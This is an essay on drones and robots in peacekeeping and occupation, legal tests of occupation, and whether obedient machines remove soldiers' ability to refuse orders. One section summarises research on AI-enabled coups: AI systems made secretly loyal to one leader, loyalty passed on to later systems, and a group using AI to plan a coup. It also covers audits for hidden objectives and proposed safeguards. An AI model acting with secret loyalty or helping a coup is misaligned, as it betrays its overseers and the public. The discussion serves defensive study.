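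Drones have helped peacekeepers save lives. In May 2014 a drone crew saw a boat sinking on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers in speedboats rescued 14 people. The drone found them much sooner than a patrol could have, but it could not pull anyone out of the water.

Governments had objected before the first flight. Rwanda told the Security Council in early 2013 that Africa should not become a laboratory for foreign intelligence equipment. UN investigators had accused Rwanda of supporting M23, so it had an obvious reason not to want cameras along its border, but other countries also worry about who might see the pictures.

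When MONUSCO offered to share its drone pictures with aid organisations, they feared this would blur the difference between soldiers and aid workers, according to UNU-MERIT, a UN University institute in Maastricht. An armed group that thinks a clinic gets its information from military drones may attack the clinic. UNU-MERIT also points out that drones collect huge amounts of information about people without their knowledge or consent. The views of eastern Congo's residents on the drones are harder to establish, because most published objections came from governments and organisations.

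A mission needs the host government's consent for its drones as well as its soldiers. In October 2022 Mali's military government stopped permitting flights by the German drone that watched the area around the UN base in Gao. Patrols then had much less warning of ambushes. In June 2023 Mali told the whole mission to leave.

Drones can also come under attack. M23 had taken up arms again by February 2024, when someone in an area it held fired a surface-to-air missile at a MONUSCO drone and missed, according to a UN document seen by AFP. In January 2025 M23 captured Goma again with Rwandan support, although the UN had been watching the area from the air for more than a decade.

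UNU-MERIT describes what can go wrong when a mission moves its troops to a new crisis and leaves drones to monitor the old one. The drones may deter attacks because they can record them. But if they record a massacre and nobody comes, local people will know that the UN saw it happen. They may then trust the UN less than if it had never claimed to be watching.

Even missions with troops often fail to respond. The UN's internal auditors reviewed 507 incidents involving civilians that missions reported between 2010 and 2013, and found that missions responded immediately to only 101, or 20%. In June 2014 attackers killed at least 30 people in the Congolese village of Mutarule. Human Rights Watch found that peacekeepers at a base nine kilometres away had received calls for help but did not go to the village that night. They already knew about the attack, so better surveillance pictures would not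 have solved the problem.

Suppose a drone spots armed men who will reach a village on foot in 40 minutes. If the nearest patrol is 30 minutes away by road, the warning may save the village. If the patrol is three hours away, the drone's operator can phone the village and tell people to run, which may still save many of them, and then record what happens. Adding drones makes each patrol more effective, but a mission that gives up its patrols to pay for drones will detect more attacks and stop fewer of them.

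An armed drone could arrive in time, but it would then have to distinguish the attackers from frightened villagers. UNU-MERIT expects that private contractors far away would operate most such drones, and that people who associate drones with American strikes would resent them. Peace Science Digest warns that in robust peacekeeping, where the UN uses force against groups that threaten civilians, those groups may take revenge on civilians they suspect of siding with the UN. Troops who attack an armed group can stay in the village for the following week in case the group retaliates, but a drone has to fly home to refuel.

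### Fewer soldiers, more interest in machines

In October 2025, UN officials announced that a shortage of money would force them to send home 13,000 to 14,000 troops and police, about a quarter of those in nine missions.

The estimates of battlefield deaths give a rough idea of how many more people could die after such a cut. If every soldier reduces deaths by the same percentage, cutting a mission from 10,000 troops to 7,500 would raise deaths from about six a month to about eight for each rebel group. This is only an illustration, because it treats a statistical pattern from past wars as cause and effect. Nobody has a similar estimate for drones, so a commander cannot know how many drones would make up for 2,500 missing soldiers, or whether any number would.

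The UN is also reconsidering what its missions are for. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General to review all forms of peace operations. *The Future of Peacekeeping, New Models, and Related Capabilities* (El-Ghassim Wane, Paul Williams and Ai Kihara-Hunt, 2024), a study for the UN's peacekeeping department, set out 30 types of mission that the UN could combine as needed, from monitoring a ceasefire to protecting civilians.

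Machines suit some peacekeeping missions much better than others. A small team with drones and ground sensors might monitor a ceasefire along an empty stretch of border, provided that both sides want it to hold and somebody can investigate disputed incidents. Protecting a town requires people who can get between a crowd and its victims, take in families at night and talk to the militia commander. Governments may choose observation missions because they are cheap, even in wars where civilians need protection.

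### The costs of sending people

More than 4,400 peacekeepers have died since 1948. In May 2025 the UN honoured 57 who had died in 2024. Illness and accidents have killed more peacekeepers than attacks have, so sending fewer people would save lives even in a quiet country. But attacks are changing. In December 2025 drones killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers at a UN logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan. A mission might have expected its staff to be safe at such a base.

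Peacekeepers have also harmed the people they were sent to protect. The UN recorded 102 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse in its peacekeeping and political missions in 2024, and 84 of them concerned the missions in the Congo and the Central African Republic. Punishment is uncertain because of UN immunity and because prosecuting troops is left to their home countries.

The true number of cases is certainly higher. Beber and colleagues (2017) surveyed young women in and around Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. More than half of those aged 18 to 30 had exchanged sex for money or goods, and more than three-quarters of these women had done so with UN personnel. The UN prohibits its staff from buying sex, but few of these women would appear in a count of formal allegations.

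A robot cannot rape anyone or father a child and leave, and it could not have brought cholera to Haiti. This is a serious argument for machines, and defenders of human presence tend to ignore it. But machines reduce abuse only if they leave a mission with fewer staff who have power over local people. Drones and robots need mechanics, guards and operators, and if these people live in a base beside a poor town, some of the old risks remain. Blaming "human presence" in general would also excuse the UN too easily. It could send home contingents with bad records, and the countries that supply troops could prosecute offenders.

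### Would people obey a robot guard?

A robot at a checkpoint is of little use if people ignore it. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University published four experiments on this in 2019, with funding from the US Navy's research office. They recruited all the participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first experiment, 99 people looked at pictures of a muscular metal robot checking visitors at the entrance to an office building. The robot was either polite or rude to a visitor who was young or old, male or female. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the polite robot 3.5 for friendliness and the rude one 1.7. They also found the polite robot fairer and less intimidating. The visitors' age and sex made no significant difference, even when the robot was rude to an old woman.

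The second experiment tested the wording. On average, the 118 participants rated "Hello. Would you mind letting me inspect your bag?" 4.6 for politeness. The average was 1.2 when the guard said "Stop" and demanded the bag.

The third and fourth experiments compared the robot with a human guard. One used pictures with 101 participants, and the other used 12-second animations with 213. Politeness again had a large effect, but the researchers found no significant difference between the robot and the human. In the animated version, participants rated polite guards 4.3 for appropriate behaviour and rude guards 2.1.

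The lack of a significant difference between the robot and human guards does not prove that people respond to them in the same way. Each participant saw either the robot or the human, which made any difference between the two harder to detect, whereas every participant saw both polite and rude guards, which made that contrast obvious.

The participants were also judging someone else's encounter from home, so they had no reason to fear the guard. The experiments did not measure whether anyone would obey the guard. A woman in a town where soldiers have robbed her neighbours might prefer a robot that cannot steal, or she might be terrified of it. Ratings from American internet users do not show how she would react. The finding about politeness is easier to apply, because a mission can have its robots say "Hello" at almost no cost.

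Researchers have also tested whether a robot can hinder someone who does not intend to obey it. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) describes an experiment in which 150 men, mostly in their twenties, each played a school shooter. They had five minutes to shoot as many computer-controlled characters as they could in a virtual copy of Columbine High School.

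In most versions, two autonomous robots, one on each floor, tracked the shooter through the school's cameras and tried to get in his way. An "aggressive" robot predicted where he would be in five seconds and raced there, while a "passive" one followed five metres behind him. Each row below covers 30 participants.

| Robots | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| None | 35.2 |
| Aggressive, with no other distraction | 32.1 |
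| Aggressive, with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive, with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive, with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The last version had 46.6% fewer victims than the version without robots. Most of the improvement came from the smoke, which made it hard to aim. Adding lights and a siren made no significant difference, and robots that were only present did little. Across all the versions with robots, the number of victims fell by about a quarter, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

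McClurg describes the group without robots as coming from an earlier study. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which may have affected the comparison. The simulated robots also had perfect sensors, and the paper acknowledges that a real shooter might learn to ignore or destroy a robot. Smoke might also slow pupils trying to escape. The experiment is a reason to test robots that obstruct attackers, for example at the gate of a displaced people's camp, but it offers little support for relying on a robot's presence alone.

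McClurg reviews other experiments on obedience, which had mixed results. In one, people were more likely to comply with a robot security guard if they thought it seemed human, but several studies found that making a robot look more human had no significant effect. In another, people doing a tedious computer task protested more when a robot ran the session than when a person did. A 2021 study found that people were less likely to comply when a robot punished them, and might not accept that it had the right to punish them.

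A robot's authority may matter more than its appearance. Hou and colleagues (2023) put participants in a team with a human and a robot and found that whichever had authority influenced them more. An experimenter can give a robot authority in a laboratory, but people at a UN checkpoint would decide for themselves how much it had. They would soon learn whether anyone responded when they walked past it without stopping.

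## Can machines occupy a territory?

An army that occupies a town takes over its government's job, and the residents have to obey whether or not they accept the army's right to be there. Armies can now watch a territory and shoot into it without keeping soldiers inside. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that keeps control in this way is still an occupier. This matters to the residents because an occupier owes them much more than an ordinary enemy does.

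### What makes a territory occupied?

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, an army occupies a territory once it actually has authority over it, and only in those parts where it can exercise that authority. This is a test of fact, so a state cannot avoid being an occupier by denying that it is one. Article 43 makes the occupier responsible for public order and safety and requires it to respect local law unless absolutely prevented from doing so. The authentic French text refers to public order and civil life, so the occupier's responsibility covers schools and trade as well as crime.

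The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied a strict version of this test to Uganda, whose army held parts of the eastern Congo between 1998 and 2003. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the judges ruled that Ugandan troops occupied an area only if they were stationed there and had also "substituted their own authority for that of the Congolese Government".

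The judges found proof of this only in the district of Ituri, where the Ugandan commander had created a new province and appointed its governor. Uganda admitted that it had "administrative control" of Kisangani Airport, but the judges found no evidence that its troops there amounted to an occupation. Because Uganda occupied Ituri, it was responsible there for failing to prevent other armed groups from attacking civilians, as well as for what its own soldiers did.

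Judge Pieter Kooijmans objected that modern invaders often avoid setting up an administration, and that the Court's test could let them escape an occupier's duties. Under that test, robots guarding an airport would not establish an occupation merely by being there, just as the Ugandan soldiers at Kisangani did not.

### Can a state occupy a territory from outside?

Gaza is the main test case. Israel withdrew its troops and settlers in 2005, and its government had declared in the withdrawal plan that there would then be "no basis for claiming that the Gaza Strip is occupied territory". Under the same plan, Israel kept control of Gaza's airspace, coastal waters and land perimeter (Iwasawa, 2024, *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa*).

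Israel's Supreme Court held in 2008 that Israel no longer had effective control of Gaza and had no general duty to look after its residents, although it still owed them some humanitarian duties. In two 2015 cases about the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, the European Court of Human Rights stated that occupation is inconceivable without "boots on the ground" and that control of the air or sea is not enough.

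The ICJ took a different view in an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), the test is whether the occupier has established its authority and can still exercise it, and its troops need not be there at all times. Israel still controlled Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, import and export taxes, and a buffer zone inside the fence. It therefore kept some of an occupier's duties, in proportion to its control.

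Lawyers call this the functional approach. As Iwasawa notes, it allowed the Court to avoid deciding whether Gaza was still occupied after 2005. The Court also did not list Israel's remaining duties. Cleveland tried to do so in *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland*. She thought Israel had no general duty to keep public order inside Gaza, because it did not run the territory from day to day and Hamas did after 2007. But she thought Israel's control of the crossings and the sea obliged it to ensure supplies of food and medicine and to let relief in.

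In October 2025 the Court went further and called Israel an occupying power in Gaza, after Israeli control had greatly increased during the war. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, the law professor Raphaël van Steenberghe criticizes the judges for not explaining when a territory becomes occupied again. He also calls the functional approach highly controversial if it applies to all occupations, not only those that have formally ended.

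### An occupation that begins with machines

The Gaza opinions help people whose occupier sends in soldiers and later replaces them with machines, but they help less if no soldier ever arrives. Grote (2024), in *The Janus Face of 'Effective Control'*, reads the 2024 opinion as implying that a state must establish control through physical presence but can then keep it by being able to return within a reasonable time. She thinks this asymmetry is necessary because otherwise every strong state would count as occupying any weak neighbour it could quickly invade.

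Suppose a state destroys a town's police station with drones, drives armed ground robots to the main crossroads and announces a curfew through their loudspeakers. The mayor flees and people stay indoors. If only soldiers count as physical presence, the town is not occupied, and the attacker can rule it without an occupier's duty to feed residents and keep order.

That result is hard to defend. Article 42 refers to the authority of an army, and the army's robots are giving orders that people obey. Grote explains that the law of occupation exists because an invader who displaces a government makes the population dependent on him, and the people in this town depend on whoever controls the robots. Her worry about strong neighbours does not apply, because this state has used its power and not merely possessed it. A court could therefore reasonably treat the robots as the army's presence in the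 town. Drones that only fly overhead would be a weaker case, since they might not have replaced the local government. No court has had to decide this, and Brehm leaves open when a state that uses autonomous weapons becomes an occupier.

Grote also identifies a loophole that does not depend on machines. A state might drive out a government, refuse to run the hospitals, and argue that it has no duty to provide health care because it exercises no authority over health care. Remote control would make this excuse more plausible, because a state with no staff in a town can more easily claim that it runs nothing there.

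Human rights treaties might protect the residents even if the law of occupation does not, but only if the residents come under the state's jurisdiction. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that NATO's bombing of Belgrade had not brought the victims under the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. But the Dutch checkpoint in Iraq came under Dutch jurisdiction even though, as Brehm notes, Dutch soldiers were not manning it. She cites a critic who finds it strange that soldiers who corner civilians in an alley might have to answer for killing them, while a sniper a kilometre away would not. Brehm argues that people whom an armed machine watches and could attack at any time must be under the jurisdiction of the state that uses it, though judges have not extended jurisdiction that far.

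### Gun posts at the Gaza fence and in the West Bank

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns in armoured posts along the Gaza fence in about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms, many of them young women doing their military service, watched the cameras and needed a commander's permission before aiming and firing. The guns helped to enforce the buffer zone that the ICJ later counted as part of Israel's authority over Gaza. Defense News had reported in 2007 that there were plans for the system to eventually fire without human intervention, but commanders wanted to keep a person in the loop at first.

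On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the gun posts, cameras and communication towers. Its fighters then broke through the fence and overran the base at Nahal Oz, where they killed more than 50 soldiers, including many of the women who watched the cameras. The New York Times reported that commanders had thought they needed fewer soldiers near the fence because they trusted the remote system. The guns had worked against a few people approaching on foot, but they depended on towers that an attacker could destroy in minutes.

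In the West Bank, the machines are much closer to daily life. In September 2022, the Israeli army mounted a remotely operated launcher above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. The army said it was testing the system for dispersing crowds and would not use live ammunition. That November, the Associated Press reported that similar turrets above the al-Aroub refugee camp fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets at stone-throwers. Software tracked the targets, but the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said a soldier chose whom to aim at and what to fire.

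### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian ground robots have done more of what soldiers do when they hold land. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without sending infantry. Flying drones and a ground robot carrying explosives attacked their position. When a second robot approached, the Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone led them to the Ukrainian lines.

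The same formation later reported that a robot with a heavy machine gun had held a front-line position for about six weeks with no soldiers beside it. Crews reportedly serviced and rearmed it about every two days. Both accounts come from the unit that ran the robots, and it has an interest in publicising its successes. However, it also released video of the surrender.

| Place | What the machine did | What people did |
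|---|---|---|
| Gaza fence | Carried the gun and cameras | Watched, authorised, aimed and fired; patrolled the fence |
| Hebron and al-Aroub | Tracked targets; fired less-lethal rounds | Chose targets and ammunition; checked papers and made arrests |
| Kharkiv region, surrender | Attacked the position; led the prisoners away | Steered the machines; searched and guarded the prisoners |
| Ukrainian front line, six weeks | Stayed in the position and carried the gun | Directed its fire; repaired and reloaded it |

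None of these machines is known to have used force on a person without a human making the decision. In the Ukrainian cases, Ukraine was also defending its own territory, not occupying someone else's, and few if any civilians remained where the fighting took place. These cases are good evidence that a robot can stop soldiers from taking a trench, but a poor guide to governing a town, where almost everyone who approaches the robot is a civilian with a reason to be there.

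### Which duties can an occupier perform from a distance?

An occupier must do much more than hold ground. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 adds detailed duties to those in the Hague Regulations, and some of them specify where the work must be done.

| Duty | What machines or distant staff could do | What needs people in the territory |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Watch streets, take reports by phone, give warnings | Searching, arresting, interviewing frightened witnesses |
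| Courts | Translate, keep records, connect distant witnesses | The trial itself, because the occupier's military courts must sit in the occupied country (Article 66) |
| Food | Track stocks, scan lorries, permit deliveries | Distributing food fairly and settling disputes about it |
| Health | Give medical advice by video, fly in medicines | Nursing, surgery, controlling an epidemic |
| Detention | Watch corridors, monitor alarms | Guarding and caring for prisoners, who must stay in the occupied country (Article 76) |

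Article 76 also requires women detainees to be under the direct supervision of women, which a robot cannot provide. Courts must sit in the occupied country so that trials stay close to the accused, their witnesses and their families. An army could perhaps argue that a judge who appears on a screen in a courtroom there meets this requirement, but a judge in another country would make it harder to keep trials close to those people.

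The people in the last column need not come from the occupying state. Local judges, police officers and nurses usually keep working during an occupation, which the law encourages. A state with few soldiers in a territory could meet many of its duties by paying local staff and letting them work without interference. This fails when local officials have fled, or when residents threaten to kill them as collaborators. If a militia starts murdering its neighbours, someone has to go in and stop the killing, as Uganda should have done in Ituri.

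If the population lacks supplies, Article 59 requires an occupier to agree to relief and make it easier to deliver. Van Steenberghe explains that this duty is unconditional, whereas other parties to a war can refuse consent to relief, though perhaps not arbitrarily. Distance is a weaker excuse for failing this duty than for failing any other, because a state that controls a crossing with cameras and a remotely operated gate can open it as easily as close it.

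### Would robots make occupations longer?

Soldiers' deaths are one of the main reasons governments end occupations. Israel kept troops in a strip of southern Lebanon from 1985 to 2000. After a helicopter collision in 1997 killed 73 soldiers on their way there, a group of soldiers' mothers led a campaign for withdrawal that helped turn public opinion against the occupation. If robots had held the outposts, fewer soldiers would have died, and Israel might have stayed longer.

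The law does little to replace this pressure. In its 2024 opinion, the ICJ confirmed that occupation is supposed to be temporary but that the law of occupation sets no time limit. Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory had then lasted more than 57 years. The Court found Israel's continued presence unlawful on other grounds, namely the ban on acquiring territory by force and the Palestinians' right to self-determination.

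Robots might also make governments more willing to start an occupation. An article published by Wavell Room, a British military website, attributes NATO's decision to rely on air power over Kosovo in 1999 largely to fear of casualties. Bombing was enough to make Serbian forces leave, but NATO then had to send about 50,000 troops to keep order. Until now, remote weapons have reduced the number of soldiers a government must put at risk to win such a war much more than the number it needs to govern afterwards. Robots that could patrol and guard would reduce the number needed afterwards too.

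Machines would probably not reduce the number of people needed to occupy a territory by as much as their supporters hope. In 1995 the RAND analyst James Quinlivan estimated that the most demanding operations to restore order had needed about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 40,000 people for a territory of two million. If machines took over every guard post and did a quarter of the work, 30,000 people would still have to be there, and insurgents could still attack them. Quinlivan's figure is only a rule of thumb from a few past cases, but it suggests that most of the savings would go to states that want to contain a population from outside, as Israel did in Gaza, rather than govern it.

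Supporters of robots can reply that a long occupation without frightened soldiers may be better for the residents than a short one with them. Many of the checkpoint shootings in Iraq happened because soldiers feared car bombs. The Israeli army similarly argued that its turrets would save lives on both sides.

This reply is strong if the occupation would last equally long with robots or human troops. If robots halved the number of civilians killed each year but made the occupation three times as long, more civilians would die in total. The residents would also spend those extra years under foreign rule, without a vote, and watched from above by armed machines they cannot reason with. Nobody has measured either effect, because no army has yet run an occupation mainly with machines.

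### Do occupiers owe people a decision?

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) object to autonomous weapons in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, and their objection fits occupation especially well. They see modern war as states using executive power against individuals, so they argue that basic principles of administrative law should apply to it. In their view, someone who holds power over a person must exercise discretion, which means considering that person's case before deciding. A pre-programmed weapon cannot do this, because its makers fixed the decision before the person appeared.

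The principle is familiar in peacetime. English courts allow an official to follow a policy as long as he is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Heyns made a similar argument about the right to life in policing. Lieblich and Benvenisti derive the duty from the possession of power, so it also applies in war, where human rights law restrains soldiers less. Brehm reports that they regard targeting itself as a form of control over people.

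An autonomous robot could enforce a curfew by firing sponge-tipped bullets at anyone outside after eight. Its programmers might have made exceptions for ambulances and women in labour, but not for a man looking for his confused elderly father. A soldier could let the man pass or walk with him. The robot could only apply its list, and the man would have nobody to ask for an exception.

One objection is that soldiers often use their discretion badly or have none. Some will send the man home because their orders say so, and others because they dislike his people. A robot would at least treat everyone alike. Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument does not require soldiers to decide well every time, but it is less persuasive where orders leave them no choice. An army that wants to rely on this argument has to give its soldiers real authority to make exceptions.

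Newer AI poses the same problem here as for Heyns, because a model might understand what the man says about his father and let him through. *Programmed to Obey (2025)* offers one answer for war. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, and the article argues that the human capacity to do better than the law requires is valuable, even if machines follow the rules more reliably.

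A remotely operated robot avoids the objection if its operator can hear the man and has the authority to let him pass. The operator also needs time. An operator who supervises 12 gates, each with 100 people passing through an hour, has three seconds per person.

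## Does it matter that human police and soldiers can refuse orders?

A soldier who can let one man through a curfew can also refuse to enforce the curfew at all. A ruler who wants to crush his opponents needs thousands of people to make arrests, guard prisoners and fire into crowds, and he cannot be sure they will do it. If machines did this work and always obeyed, he would not have to worry about refusals. This objection to robots would still apply if they made fewer mistakes than police officers, because it is about who can use them and for what.

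### From killer robots to AI-enabled coups

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic warned in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that a dictator could turn emotionless robots on his own people without fearing that his troops would change sides. Heyns wrote in his 2013 UN report that states might use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations. He also repeated a remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

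That remark can also support using robots. Disobedient soldiers have overthrown elected governments, including Chile's in 1973, and machines that obeyed only a lawful government could not. Whether obedience is dangerous depends on who gives the orders and whether anything else restrains them.

In *How would international human rights law deal with a potentially automized future?*, Kapapelo (2021) worries that governments could combine autonomous weapons with mass surveillance and program them to target groups they consider undesirable. Surveillance matters to the refusal argument because finding opponents, like using force against them, used to require many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 and an even larger number of informers.

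Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Its main mechanism has five steps:

1. Even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers fight for him, officials carry out his decisions, and workers keep the economy running.
2. These people can refuse to cooperate, which limits what he can do.
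3. AI systems become good enough to do their jobs.
4. The leader replaces them with systems that are loyal to him personally.
5. He can then break the law, because he no longer needs the cooperation of anyone who might refuse.

Someone at an AI company might also train a system to be secretly loyal to him rather than to the army that bought it, and that system might pass the loyalty on to later systems it helps to build. A small group might instead keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or break into military computers. They would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other troops stayed in their barracks.

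The fourth step is the least certain. Generals and legislators would have to let a leader replace human soldiers with machines loyal to him, and they could refuse while they still had soldiers. But he might call the change modernisation or say that a rival country was doing the same, and they might not recognise his intentions until it was too late to object.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose these safeguards, among others:

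- AI companies should write rules against helping with coups into their systems' instructions and their government contracts.
- Independent teams should test systems for secret loyalties, and companies should protect them against tampering.
- Companies should share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them to itself.
- Armies should buy AI systems from more than one supplier.
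- No single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

The last rule would partly replace soldiers' ability to refuse orders, because a plotter would need other commanders to join him. It would give protesters less protection from a government whose commanders all agree to attack them.

Testing for secret loyalties is difficult but possible. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, but the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, did not. An army that gets only a finished product from its supplier would have much the same access as the fourth team.

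### How often do security forces defect?

The refusal argument depends on police and soldiers refusing orders often enough to matter. The best-known data come from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

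The article counts a defection only when orders break down on a large scale, so a few desertions do not qualify. When governments met campaigns with violence, defections more than quadrupled the campaigns' chances of success. Security forces defected in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns therefore won without a large defection, some perhaps because civil servants stopped cooperating.

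These figures cannot show how many campaigns succeeded because soldiers refused orders. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing, so their defection may be partly a result of the campaign's success. Stephan and Chenoweth call their causal claims tentative and acknowledge that their data leave out campaigns that governments crushed at the start, when the security forces presumably obeyed. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) also discusses how researchers may have overlooked less visible cases.

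Other researchers dispute the main finding itself. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) claimed in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. They published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, say that the book misreported some results and that others change when the statistical model is adjusted in modest, reasonable ways. They do not claim that nonviolence backfires. The refusal argument can hold despite this dispute, because it requires only that soldiers' refusal sometimes stops a ruler, not that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones.

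Stephan and Chenoweth expected soldiers to defect more often when protesters were peaceful, but found no significant effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suggest this is because earlier research lumped different kinds of disloyalty together. They find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more likely during violent campaigns. Using robots against peaceful protesters would therefore remove a check that consists largely of soldiers deliberately doing their jobs badly.

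In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, whereas robots ordered to seal the building would have done so without delay. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, the 190 legislators who had got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police with making that vote possible.

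Protesters have recently had less success. Mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010, according to the Nonviolent Action Lab, a Harvard research group. This is a reason not to assume that soldiers' refusal to obey orders will save a movement. It does not prove that soldiers have become more obedient, since movements also lose because they are small or divided.

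### Leipzig, Beijing and Józefów

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready to stop them, and many people expected a massacre. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the Communist Party in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions but did not get an answer in time. He and the local police chief let the march pass, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later (Mary Sarotte, *The Collapse*, 2014).

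Historians have not found a written order to fire in Leipzig, although people often remember it as the night when the troops refused to shoot. Local officials faced a far larger crowd than they had planned for, with men they could not fully rely on, and decided not to try to disperse it. This may be how the check usually works. A leader who expects his men to refuse may never give the order, so there is no refusal to record. Hackenberg would have had one less reason to hesitate if he had commanded obedient robots.

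In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. In a video of his trial, leaked in November 2025, he explains that a commander who handled such a mission badly could go down in history as a sinner. The court sentenced him to five years in prison.

His refusal had little effect because the army replaced him. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter Beijing, surrounded their lorries and argued with the soldiers. The army withdrew these troops, kept them away from the protesters and brought in more units from other parts of the country. On the night of 3 June, the 38th Group Army shot its way towards Tiananmen Square under another commander. The army killed at least several hundred people in the city, and perhaps thousands.

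Soldiers and police may obey even when refusing would do them little harm. Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German unit of nearly 500 men, many of them middle-aged policemen from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, its commander told the men to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

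In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the German policemen assigned to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów eventually avoided doing so. Officers did not seriously punish those who refused. Browning attributed the killing mainly to conformity and deference to authority, whereas Daniel Goldhagen argued in 1996 that the men killed because they hated Jews. The men who avoided shooting did not save the village's Jews, because enough others were willing to shoot.

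### When refusal works

Refusal by individuals rarely stops an atrocity, because a few willing people can kill many others. In these cases, refusal or the threat of it mattered most when it involved many people or a commander nobody could replace in time, and when the ruler's grip on power was already uncertain. Yoon needed soldiers to act within hours, so even a delay could defeat him, whereas the Chinese leadership had two weeks to find other troops.

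Refusal can also come too late for many people. In August 2024 Bangladesh's army chief decided that his soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the next day. The UN's human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people had died in the protests by then, most of them shot by security forces.

Rulers already try to avoid refusals by choosing who serves. *The dictator's legionnaires*, a study of the years 1946 to 2010, argues that foreign recruits are loyal to whoever pays them because they have few ties to the population, and finds support for the claim that their presence deters mass uprisings. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* similarly argues that security forces with personal ties to the dictator should be more willing to repress protests. Obedient robots would give more rulers forces that follow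 orders, without the need to hire foreigners or cultivate personal ties.

Occupying soldiers are also foreigners. Stephan and Chenoweth note that differences of language, religion and culture may reduce protesters' influence over the other side, so refusal is probably a weaker check under occupation than in domestic policing. More than 600 Israeli reservists eventually signed a 2002 letter refusing to serve in the occupied territories, but the occupation continued. In peacekeeping, refusal often does harm. A contingent that refuses the UN commander's order to go to a village leaves the villagers unprotected.

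Even in domestic policing, people sometimes refuse orders for bad reasons. In 1914 dozens of British army officers in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than help impose self-government on Ulster. An officer might also refuse to protect a minority he despises, whereas a robot would at least go where it was sent.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that police and soldiers sometimes violate rights "egregiously", but says that people also uphold the rights of others every day. Battalion 101 shows that this can do little to protect a particular victim. The ability to refuse orders is a stronger reason not to let one leader control an entire security force than it is to expect a given officer to behave well.

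### How many people would a ruler still need?

Remotely operated robots still have operators, who can refuse. How much this limits a ruler depends on how many operators he needs.

Suppose a crackdown on a capital city takes 8,000 armed police, and the government has 10,000, of whom 500 would fire on any crowd if told to. It has to rely on at least 7,500 officers who might refuse. If it instead buys 8,000 robots, and one operator can direct 20 of them, it needs only 400 operators and can choose them all from the 500. The other officers may be as reluctant as before, but the government no longer needs them for the crackdown.

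One person can direct 20 armed robots only if the robots do most of the work themselves. If each robot needs its own operator, as the New York police's robots do, the government still needs 8,000 willing people, as well as mechanics and guards. Remote operation alone therefore does little to reduce the check that comes from people's ability to refuse orders. Most of the reduction comes from making robots autonomous enough for one operator to control many.

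Distance may still make operators less likely to refuse. The protesters in Beijing could climb onto a lorry and talk to the soldiers, but they could not have found a control room in another province. A government could also hire operators abroad, and would not have to bring them into the country as it does with foreign recruits. But an operator in no danger cannot tell himself that he has to shoot to survive, and he may find it easier to pretend that his video has failed.

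### Could engineers build a machine that refuses?

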